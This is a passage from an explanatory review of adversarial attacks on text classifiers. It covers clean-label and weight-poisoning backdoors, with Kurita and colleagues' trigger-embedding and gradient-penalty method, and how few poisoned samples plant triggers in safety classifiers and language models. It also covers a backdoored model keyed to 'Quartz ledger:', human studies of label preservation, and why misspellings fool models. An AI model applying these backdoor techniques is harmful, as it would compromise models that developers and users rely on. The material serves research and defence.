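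Anyone who reads the training examples can notice a wrong label and suspect an attack. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already belong to the target class, so every label is right. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) used a writing style as the trigger instead of a word. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time when 1% or 2% of the training texts carried the trigger. On a hate-speech dataset, it never succeeded at 0.5% and succeeded only about 60% of the time at 10%. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed near 90% throughout. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that attackers can also use a particular sentence structure, so a planted trigger doesn't have to contain any fixed word.

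### Planting a trigger in downloaded weights

Developers often download a model such as BERT and fine-tune it on their own data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) examines whether someone who publishes tampered weights can still control the classifier after fine-tuning. The attack may fail because fine-tuning on clean data can erase the trigger.

Let *L*ₚ be the loss on texts with the trigger, measured against the attacker's label, and *L*ғ the developer's ordinary loss. After one fine-tuning step of size *η*, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

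−*η* × (gradient of *L*ₚ · gradient of *L*ғ).

Suppose the gradients of the attacker's and developer's losses are (1, 2) and (−2, 0), and the step size is 0.1. Their inner product is −2, so one step of the developer's training raises the attacker's loss by about 0.2 and weakens the trigger. Kurita and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the poisoning loss whenever this product is negative. The penalty favours weights where the developer's training does not undo the attacker's.

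They also replace the embedding of each trigger word before training. To make "cf" a sign of a positive review, they set its embedding to the average of the embeddings of ten words strongly associated with positive reviews, which they expect to be words like "great". Fine-tuning barely changes this embedding because "cf" rarely occurs in the developer's data.

The triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". The attackers inserted one trigger into each film review, three into each possibly offensive message and 30 into each email, in proportion to text length. Label flip rate is the share of texts outside the target class that the classifier assigns to that class once they contain the trigger. All the classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT.

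| Task and target label | Flip rate, clean weights | Flip rate, poisoned weights | Score on ordinary texts, clean weights | Score on ordinary texts, poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (positive) | 4.2% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Toxicity (not toxic) | 7.3% | 100% | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Spam (not spam) | 0.4% | 57.8% | 99.0 | 98.8 |

The scores are accuracy for sentiment and F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the other two. In one example, a review called a film "lifeless", and inserting "cf" before that word raised the review's predicted probability of being positive from 0.10% to 100%. The trigger's position in the review made no difference.

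In these tests, the attackers knew which data the developer would fine-tune on. When they practised on a similar dataset instead, the flip rate was still 100% for sentiment and at least 96.7% for toxicity. For spam it was 60.5%, and the F1 score on ordinary mail fell to 68.8, low enough for a developer to notice. Kurita and colleagues think spam is harder to disguise because the emails contain so many other signs of it, such as repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes.

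The attackers also made the model treat the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as signs of a positive review, which shows that triggers need not be rare strings. The flip rate was again 100%, and the model classified 92% of ordinary reviews correctly. A company could in principle use such a model to make sentiment analysis favour its own name.

The attack's success depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. With a higher learning rate (larger training steps) and smaller batches, the flip rate for sentiment fell to 63.1%, or to between 50% and 56% when the attackers had only a similar dataset. The same settings lowered a clean model's accuracy by 2 points. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning erases triggers stored in a model's later layers, so it puts them in the first layers.

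### How many poisoned examples does it take?

The best recent evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs matters more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier work usually used the percentage, which would make large datasets safer. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 poisoned examples reliably planted a trigger in a safety classifier, whether the training set had about 8,000 examples or about 33,000.

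A better-known result concerns language models rather than classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of a language model that was supposed to refuse harmful requests.

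Neither number is a general threshold. The hate-speech result above shows that a subtle trigger with correct labels can fail much of the time even at 10%. The effect also depends on the rest of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned examples which fail to create a backdoor on their own can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example contains both the trigger and the wrong answer, the data doesn't show whether the answer depends on the trigger. Clean examples show that it does, because they have neither. The experiments used language models and an image classifier, so the effect on text classifiers remains to be measured.

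### Comparing the two kinds of trigger

| | Universal trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Someone who can study the finished model or a similar one | Someone who supplies training data or weights |
| When | After training | Before or during training |
| Access needed to prepare it | Usually gradients, of the target or a substitute | The ability to alter training examples, or to publish weights that others will use |
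| Access needed to use it | The ability to submit a text | The ability to submit a text |
| Choice of words | Whatever the search finds | Mostly free |
| Does a test on ordinary texts reveal it? | No | Usually not |

Ordinary tests don't detect trigger words because the test texts don't contain them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small language model that answers questions correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Without that phrase, the model is as accurate as it was before the tampering, so an evaluator would have to guess the phrase to discover the backdoor through testing.

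A model's owner can look for universal triggers by running the same search an attacker would. To find planted triggers, Kurita and colleagues propose inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and looking for rare words with very high flip rates. Their triggers stood out in the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but less so in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker. Scanning single words would also miss a planted phrase if none of its words had much effect alone.

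### A strong cue that got there by accident

A word can become a powerful trigger without anyone planning it. Adding the word "nobody" made one of the SNLI models, trained on a standard public dataset, label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. The effect was about as strong as that of "cf" in the poisoned sentiment classifier.

To find the cause, Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's second sentences by pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word *w* and a label *c*,

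PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*)) ],

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" came top for contradiction. They then skipped the gradient search and simply tried words with a high PMI. In front of entailment pairs, "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%, "naked" to 3.77% and "tv" to 1.45%. "Tv" is the most telling of these, because "no" can turn a sentence into its opposite and "tv" can't.

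PMI does not distinguish a word that is associated with a label by accident from one that an attacker planted. In the invented poisoned dataset, "cf" occurs in 500 of 10,000 reviews, all labelled negative, and 5,500 reviews are negative overall. Its PMI is ln(0.05 / (0.05 × 0.55)), or about 0.6. Any other word found in 500 reviews, all negative, would have the same PMI, and a naive Bayes classifier would give it the same weight. With clean-label poisoning, an attack and an accident can produce identical data. If a rival studio posted 500 sincere bad reviews that all mentioned popcorn, every label would be correct, and 500 unconnected customers could in principle have written the same reviews.

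Universal and planted triggers differ in how the word became a cue. "Nobody" and "tv" are universal triggers because no one altered the data to create them. An investigator may not be able to tell how a word became a cue from the finished model, so classifying an unfamiliar trigger requires knowing where the data and weights came from. Some universal triggers have more complex origins than these two. When Wallace and colleagues attacked question-answering models, the words most closely associated with the answers made much weaker triggers than the ones their search found.

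Accidental cues affect an ordinary test differently from rare planted strings. Test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and share their accidental patterns, so a model may score better by relying on "nobody". Testing on texts collected elsewhere could reveal this reliance, but it would not reveal a planted trigger like "cf", which hardly ever occurs in anyone's writing.

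A common word is riskier to plant because it will appear in ordinary texts and cause visible errors, though these may be few. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) planted the word "powerful" in five kinds of classifier by poisoning 10% of the IMDB training data, and the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 0.4% to 3.5%. On SST, poisoning 1% was enough for the attack to succeed every time against BERT and RoBERTa, while an LSTM did not learn the trigger at all.

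## Whether the edited text keeps its label

Every attack success rate depends on a short argument:

1. The correct label for the edited text is the same as for the original.
2. The classifier gives the edited text a different label.
3. So the classifier is wrong about the edited text.

Running the classifier on the edited text shows whether its prediction has changed, but only a reader can judge whether the correct label has changed. Because this requires a person, most experiments assume the correct label is the same or use an automatic score instead.

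If the edit changes the correct label, a change in the classifier's label no longer shows that the classifier made an error. With two classes, both labels have switched to the other class, so the experiment counts a right answer as an error. With fourteen classes, the classifier's new label may or may not be the correct one.

### Hard cases

Replacing "good" with "bad" is the clearest example of an edit that fails to keep a text's label. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that without a rule about labels, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because one could replace "amazing" with "awful". Published attacks sometimes do nearly the same thing. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The classifier's label switched from negative to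 positive, and many readers would also judge the edited review positive. In a favourable review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on what the label records. The review with "last boring summer" stays positive if the label records what the reviewer thought of *Spider-Man*. If it recorded the mood of the whole text, the complaint about the summer would count slightly against a positive label, but only slightly, because the original already says that people "had to endure" that summer's blockbusters.

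The same is true of the French aircraft that supposedly appeared in a romantic film. DBpedia's classes describe only an article's main subject, but if the task were to tag every topic a text mentions, "film" would be a correct addition. The amount of added text also matters. One invented sentence among five leaves the subject clear, but if an attacker kept adding film trivia, readers would eventually disagree about the subject.

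A misspelling can also form another real word. Dropping one letter turns "an immortal performance" into "an immoral performance", and someone who sees only the edited version has no reason to suspect a typo. HotFlip excludes such edits, but Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow them.

If a string is completely unreadable, no label is correct, so the classifier can't be wrong about it. Few published examples are that hard to read. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* describes its garbled motorcycle text as unreadable, but most of the damage is stray letters in the spaces between words. "Suzuki" and "motorcycle" are still there, and a patient reader could classify the text.

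### Four separate requirements

Researchers often require edited text to do more than keep its label. The examples in this table all come from Morris and colleagues, who group the requirements a little differently.

| Requirement | Question for a reader | An edit that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Does the text belong in the same class? | "hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable" |
| Same meaning | Does it still say the same thing? | "a summer's day" becomes "a winter's day" |
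| Natural wording | Is it normal English? | "A grating, emaciated flick" becomes "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Unnoticed change | Does it look unaltered? | "Shall I compare thee" becomes "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Keeping a text's meaning and keeping its correct label are separate requirements, and an edit can meet one but not the other. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes the meaning, but the line is still love poetry. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but it could change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

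Showing that the classifier made an error requires only that the edited text keep its correct label. Any other requirements for the text depend on the attacker's goal. A spammer, for example, needs recipients to understand the offer, so the edits must preserve both the label and the main point. The message doesn't have to be well written, and the tampering can be noticeable.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) take a stricter view in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, arguing that an altered text is a real threat to people only if it also seems to be written by a person. Their example is a phishing email with awkward vocabulary. This is reasonable for phishing, which depends on trust, but less convincing for abuse, because the target of an insult understands "idiiot" whether or not they notice the extra letter. With misspellings, the requirements can conflict. Readers correct a misspelled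 word because they see that it is wrong, so a change nobody notices, such as "immoral", may be more likely to alter the label.

### Asking readers

The table shows five checks, in order, from *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Ebrahimi and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues' work on single-word changes, and Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Edits | Readers and texts | Original label, unedited texts | Original label, edited texts |
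|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions, misspellings and deletions made by hand | 23 students, 20 texts each | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| HotFlip's character changes | 600 news items, at least three crowd workers each | 87.49% (median) | 85.71% (median) |
| Misspellings | 100 film reviews | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| One replaced word | News items and film reviews | – | 87% (news), 93% (films) |
| Replaced words, from nine attacks | 378 adults, over 3,000 texts | 88.78% | 71.86% |

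Agreement with the labels on edited texts must be compared with agreement on unedited ones. Crowd workers agreed with about seven in eight of the labels on unedited news items, so 86% agreement on edited items is hardly a drop.

The small studies can't rule out moderate damage. The students made 230 judgements in total, ten each, so the difference between 94.2% and 94.8% amounts to one or two answers. A result of 48 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. Still, both studies of misspellings found only a small loss.

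The students were also asked to mark any place that looked altered. They marked 240 places, and 12 of these were real edits. The texts contained 594 edits, so the students found 2% of them. Because a person had written the edits carefully, the result is weak evidence about automatic attacks.

Xu and colleagues also had annotators judge texts from two rival attacks. Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of its texts that kept their label gives a rough estimate of how often it caused a genuine error.

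| Attack on BERT | Dataset | Reported success | Label kept | Estimated genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word attack | AG News | 82.7% | 87% | 72% |
| CLARE | AG News | 84.4% | 82% | 69% |
| TextFooler | AG News | 65.2% | 80% | 52% |
| Single-word attack | MR | 93.5% | 93% | 87% |
| CLARE | MR | 90.0% | 83% | 75% |
| TextFooler | MR | 72.4% | 69% | 50% |

These estimates may be too low, because readers would also have rejected some of the labels on unedited texts. Even after the correction, BERT fails on at least half of the texts it had classified correctly. The correction also changes the ranking of the attacks on AG News, where CLARE has the highest reported success but the single-word attack has the highest corrected estimate.

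### The largest study

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. Each participant labelled five edited texts and five originals in mixed order, without seeing two versions of the same text, and said whether they thought a computer had altered each one.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
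| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

Readers identified the original label of texts edited by BAE and CLARE little more often than if they had guessed between two labels, yet these texts were among the least suspicious. Both attacks, like BERTAttack, choose words with a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the sentence. A word that fits can still reverse the meaning, since "dreadful" fits most of the places where "delightful" does.

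Dyrmishi and colleagues say that participants would put 28.14% of the edited texts in a different class, and conclude that the edits changed how people understood them. But participants also disagreed with 11.22% of the original labels. Suppose they are equally reliable on edited texts, and that each edit either keeps the label or reverses it. If *q* is the share of labels reversed, then

0.8878 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1122 × *q* = 0.7186,

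which makes *q* about 22%. If the harmful edits instead make a text so unclear that readers guess, 0.5 replaces 0.1122 and *q* rises to about 44%. The study can't tell us which is closer to the truth. Either way, the premise fails often enough to change the success rates of these attacks substantially.

The number of changed words did not affect whether readers gave the correct label, though texts with more changes were less clear and looked more suspicious. Limiting the number of edits therefore does not guarantee that the text keeps its label.

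Two studies rank CLARE and TextFooler in opposite orders. On film reviews, Xu and colleagues' annotators thought CLARE kept the label 83% of the time, compared with 69% for TextFooler. In the larger study, by Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler did far better, with 85.9% to CLARE's 55.4%. Xu and colleagues counted only attacks that passed a similarity test, and they asked whether the edit preserved the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily edited texts. These differences might explain a gap in the figures, but it's not obvious why they would reverse the ranking.

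### What happens under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge meaning instead of labels. The workers saw the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70.

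*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reports that people classified the attack's texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Both results could be right even if the edits changed the meaning. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. A review can also keep its label after its meaning changes. FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack, scored only 2.67 out of 4 for preserving meaning in the larger study, but readers still gave 84.2% of its texts the correct label.

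Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It used a grammar checker and raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. It also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts. They set both thresholds at the point where the people they asked agreed that the meaning was the same.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules |
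|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The edits also became harder to spot. Judges asked to say which film reviews a computer had altered were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, against 50% for guessing.

Some attacks that still succeed under the stricter rules expose clear classifier errors. Changing "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films" made BERT classify the review as positive. But the stricter rules can also block valid attacks, because they require an edit to preserve the text's meaning when preserving its correct label would be enough. In one unfavourable review, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The stricter attack failed on that review, although few readers would change its label because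 of that word. The fall in success shows how much the success rate depends on the rules, but it probably overstates how often TextFooler changes the correct label.

### Why automatic scores are a poor substitute

Many attacks check their edits by converting the original and edited texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and measuring how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Xu and colleagues required a score of at least 0.8 on such a measure, but their annotators found that between 7% and 31% of the edited texts no longer fit their original label, depending on the attack and dataset.

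The scores measure overall similarity, but a label can depend on one word. Xu, Zhong and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "tolerable", which leaves a sentence looking much the same but can reverse its sentiment. The 0.98 and 0.8 thresholds also come from different models, whose scores aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show how much stricter the first is.

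Automatic checks of wording have similar problems. Xu, Zhong and colleagues found that a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English rated jumbled strings of words as very acceptable. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants said that 40.6% of the edited texts contained new grammar errors, while a grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

### Misspellings and insertions

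Both attacks that Morris and colleagues tested replace words with supposed synonyms, so the fall in success doesn't apply to misspellings or insertions. Most of the fall came from the rule about similar words. Without that rule, the stricter attack would have succeeded on 52.9% of the MR reviews instead of 10.6%. The rule makes little sense for "inspird", a damaged copy of "inspire" rather than a different word with its own meaning, and it can't apply to an inserted word, which has no original to compare it with.

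Morris and colleagues say that a misspelled text keeps its meaning as long as readers can work out the original words. Checks with human readers on HotFlip and on the attack by Pruthi and colleagues suggest that they usually can when there are few edits. It is less clear whether they can when there are many. DeepWordBug made as many as 30 character edits in texts of about 54 words, and according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, its developers did no human evaluation. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from texts that people would also struggle to classify.

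Insertion avoids label changes caused by replacing a word, such as "riveting" with "baffling", but inserted words can still reverse a claim or add a new one. The students' results are encouraging, but a person wrote those insertions and mixed them with other edits. None of the five checks measured how often automatic insertions alone keep the label.

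## Why small edits have large effects

Classifiers make many mistakes on edited texts that people read without trouble, even when edits that change the correct label are excluded. Researchers have suggested several causes. Classifiers may rely on single words that happen to predict a label. A misspelling may turn a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. An attacker who can try hundreds of edits needs only one that works. A model with many inputs may place most texts close to the boundary between two classes. All of these could be true at once, but they don't explain insertions and misspellings equally well.

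### Words that predict a label

"Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, so a classifier can do well by treating it as a sign of praise. A competent reader wouldn't rely on the word alone, because it could follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. Among the texts that contain the word, every label should be equally common. To measure how far a dataset departs from this ideal, they compute for each word

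z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in texts with a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word carried no information. Suppose a word occurs 100 times in a collection that is half positive and half negative, and 65 of those occurrences are in positive texts. Then z = (0.65 − 0.5) / √(0.25/100) = 0.15/0.05 = 3.

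An uninformative word has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring 3 or more. SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which "nobody" signals a contradiction, has about 28,000 distinct words, so about 38 of them would score that high by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold of about 5, which a very large number of SNLI's words still exceed.

Some of these words seem unrelated to the label. A common word that leans slightly toward one label can have as high a z as a rare word that leans strongly. For example, a word that occurs 10,000 times reaches z = 3 if just 51.5% of its occurrences are in positive texts. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment". PMI, the measure used to find "nobody", depends only on the size of the lean and would rank such words low.

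Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove a word's lean toward one label. Gardner and colleagues model this lean by imagining a writer who discards a negative text containing "amazing" with probability *r* and starts again. The share of positive texts among those with the word is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is 50% when *r* is 0 and about 65% when *r* is 0.46. A hundred times as many texts from the same writer would leave the share at 65% but raise the z-statistic from 3 to 30.

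To see whether models pick up these patterns, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to fine-tuned relatives of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words than with the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On a similar dataset with about a hundredth as much training data, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. But "nobody" and "tv" changed the labels of whole sentence pairs, and the few words with a high κ changed the labels of news items and film reviews.

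Not every such correlation is a flaw. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of language to show that a word can correlate with the label even if changing the word would never change the label. For example, if critics dislike most vampire films, "vampire" will be more common in negative reviews, yet adding the word to a review doesn't make it less favourable. Conversely, "not" might be equally common in both classes and still reverse the meaning of a sentence. Words like "vampire" are useful to an attacker, but z doesn't distinguish them from words like "dreadful", which predict a negative label for good reason. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks the correct label usually does depend on the words that correlate with it, so ignoring all of them would protect a classifier from "historic" but also remove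 the information it needs to classify reviews correctly.

The cue-word account also leaves the effect of context largely unexplained. It can't easily show why BERT classified a favourable review as negative after an attacker added "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant".

Still, this explanation predicts that the same inserted words will work on many texts, and on any model that learned from similar data. An attacker should be able to find these words by counting words in the training data, without using the model, as Wallace and colleagues did with "tv". A misspelling should do serious harm only if it changes a word the classifier relies on.

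### Letters that change the tokens

The second explanation is based on how a model represents a misspelled word. Ebrahimi and colleagues took the vectors their character-based news classifier computed for misspelled words and looked for the real words with the most similar vectors.

| Original word | After one edit | Nearest real words |
|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor |
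| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral |
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku |
| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed |

In none of these cases was the original word among the five nearest. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that a character-based model has no single "unknown" vector and must produce a separate one for every possible string. Its vector space is therefore more crowded than a word-level model's, and a small change can move a word close to a different one. This classifier places "loral" closer to "moral" than to "local", so a misspelling can add false evidence as well as remove true evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose these examples because the original word was missing from the five nearest, so the table doesn't show how often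 this happens.

*LiteToken* (2026) points out that misspellings produce rare tokens, which a subword model has seldom seen in training and so represents poorly. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly joining frequent pairs of symbols, and some of the intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary even though ordinary text hardly ever uses them. After these pieces were removed, language models became better at correcting altered words and at answering questions that contained such words.

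Misspellings seem to disrupt classifiers more by producing unfamiliar tokens than by removing information. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, put the inner letters of every word in English Wikipedia into alphabetical order, so that "person" became "peorsn". A standard BERT treats the two strings as unrelated unless they happen to share tokens. The rearrangement loses information when it makes different words identical, as with "form" and "from". But only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words in a British corpus shared their rearranged form with another word, and BERT identified the candidate that belonged in a sentence 97% of the time.

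They then trained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal text and one on text with rearranged letters. After 500,000 training steps each, the normal model classified 84.7% of SST-2 reviews correctly and the rearranged-text model 78.5%. With four times as many steps, the rearranged-text model reached 84.2%, though this comparison favors it because the normal model got no extra training. The rearrangement is also far more regular than an attacker's typos, because "person" always becomes "peorsn" and the model can learn that as a new word. That regularity makes the result useful, because it shows that scrambled letters did little lasting damage once the model had seen the same scrambled strings often enough.

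Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared how missing words and wrong characters affect nine models that turn sentences into vectors. They scored each model on how well the similarity of two vectors matched human ratings of the sentences. When they removed words or replaced characters at random at a rate ε, the share of the original score that remained was close to *e*^(−*k*ε). Across the nine models, *k* ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for missing words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for wrong characters. By these curves, removing a tenth of the words leaves 85% to 87% of the score, while replacing a tenth of the characters leaves 42% to 57%.

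Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. At the same rate, wrong characters disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as missing words did. But part of that gap arises before tokenization, because one wrong character is enough to alter a word. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵), about four times the share affected when 10% of words are missing.

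Their other comparisons are more convincing. Models that shared a tokenizer responded to wrong letters much more similarly than models with different tokenizers, and a model that read characters directly stayed robust under the same training. When they retrained eight different models with the same recipe, all eight responded almost identically to missing words but still differed widely in their response to wrong letters.

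In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) isolated the tokenizer's role by training 14 language models of about a billion parameters with different tokenizers but the same architecture, the same mix of training data and, as far as possible, the same starting values. They then asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", that native speakers had altered with typing errors, lookalike characters and other natural variations.

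Two models were substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers. One used ByT5's tokenizer, which works on single bytes and has a vocabulary of just 259 entries. It was more robust despite being trained on less text. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens, but because a byte is a very small token, this came to only about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer. The other used TokenMonster, which has ordinary multi-letter tokens but looks ahead before splitting a word. Working on bytes is therefore not the only way to limit the damage from typos. It is also not a complete solution, because every tokenizer in the study handled unusual Unicode formatting badly.

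Unfamiliar token sequences don't always make a model fail, however. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct received Chinese text split into single characters instead of its usual tokens. Its score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 on a test of general knowledge, and from 78.8 to 76.8 on arithmetic problems. Chinese characters usually have meanings of their own, so this split preserved more of the text's meaning than turning "boston" into "bo", "##sf" and "##on" does. The result suggests that the content of the fragments matters, not just their number. Similarly, Tao and colleagues found that, for the same disturbance to the tokens, removing a meaningful word changed a sentence's vector more than respelling one. Some models also seem to undo typos internally. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* identified neurons that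 respond more strongly the more typos a text contains.

In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, the character-level network was the easiest model to fool. This is unexpected if misspellings work by changing how words are split into tokens, because models that read bytes or characters should then withstand misspellings better than subword models.

### One success out of many tries

How the edits were chosen helps explain why the two sets of results differ. Tao and colleagues replaced letters at random, and the native speakers who wrote questions for Altıntaş and colleagues imitated ordinary users' variations. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit and kept the one that harmed the model's performance. A model that handles the average misspelling well can still do badly on the worst one.

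An attacker who can test many misspellings can be far more likely to fool a classifier than a typist who makes one random slip. Under Pruthi and colleagues' rules, swaps, drops and added letters give an attacker up to 221 ways to misspell "beautiful". Suppose each has a 1% chance of changing the label, independently of the others. A typist who makes one of these errors at random has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier. The chance that all 221 edits fail is 0.99²²¹, or about 11%, so an attacker who can try them all succeeds about 89% of the time.

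The result depends heavily on how many different inputs the model receives:

| Different inputs to try | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 221 | 89% |
| 1,021 | over 99.9% |

A word-level model treats nearly all misspellings of a word as the same input, so the attacker has only about one try per word. The review that begins "A triumph, relentless and beautiful" has five editable words, which gives the attacker a 5% chance of success. Success is nearly certain against a model that can distinguish all 1,021 misspellings.

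The edits' chances of success are not independent, even for models that distinguish every string, because all 221 edits damage the same word in the same text. Dozens of edits may change the prediction if the classifier is barely confident that a review is positive, but perhaps none will if every other word is strongly positive. Suppose each edit has a 10% chance of working on one review in ten and no chance on the rest. The average success rate per edit is still 1%, but an attacker with 221 tries succeeds on only 10% of reviews. If the edits to any one review either all work or all fail, the attacker succeeds on 1%. If every review had only two or three edits that worked, the average per edit would again be about 1%, but the attacker would always succeed.

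Experiments on SST suggest that the failures are concentrated in certain reviews. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one typo in a randomly chosen word reversed at least 7% of BERT's correct answers. If each edit had an independent 7% chance of success, fifty tries would succeed on 97% of reviews. Pruthi and colleagues often had hundreds of tries, but they reversed only 49%. The two teams used different typos and trained their models separately, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Many reviews seem to have several words where a single misspelling can reverse the answer, while many others have none.

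The best evidence for the search account is that the damage depends so much on how the attacker searches for edits. Random typos barely affected the networks that DeepWordBug fooled, and TextBugger missed nearly half of the BERT errors that Charmer could find. Insertion gives the attacker even more edits to try than misspelling does, since the inserted words can come from the whole vocabulary.

Search explains how an attacker finds an error, but not why the classifier makes one. A person shown all 221 misspellings of "beautiful" would recognise the word in nearly every one. Trying many misspellings helps the attacker only if some of them work, which requires a different kind of flaw in the classifier.

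If the account is right, accuracy on random typos should be a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. Models that distinguish more strings should lose more accuracy when an attacker searches thoroughly for harmful edits. The byte-level models that did so well on natural errors could be easy targets for an attacker who tests every byte.

### Many dimensions and fragile features

The fourth explanation comes from research on images. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change every input by at most ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the score can shift by 0.1 in a model with 100 inputs and by 100 in a model with 100,000. Each pixel changes too little for anyone to notice, but the combined shift can be large enough to change the classifier's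 answer.

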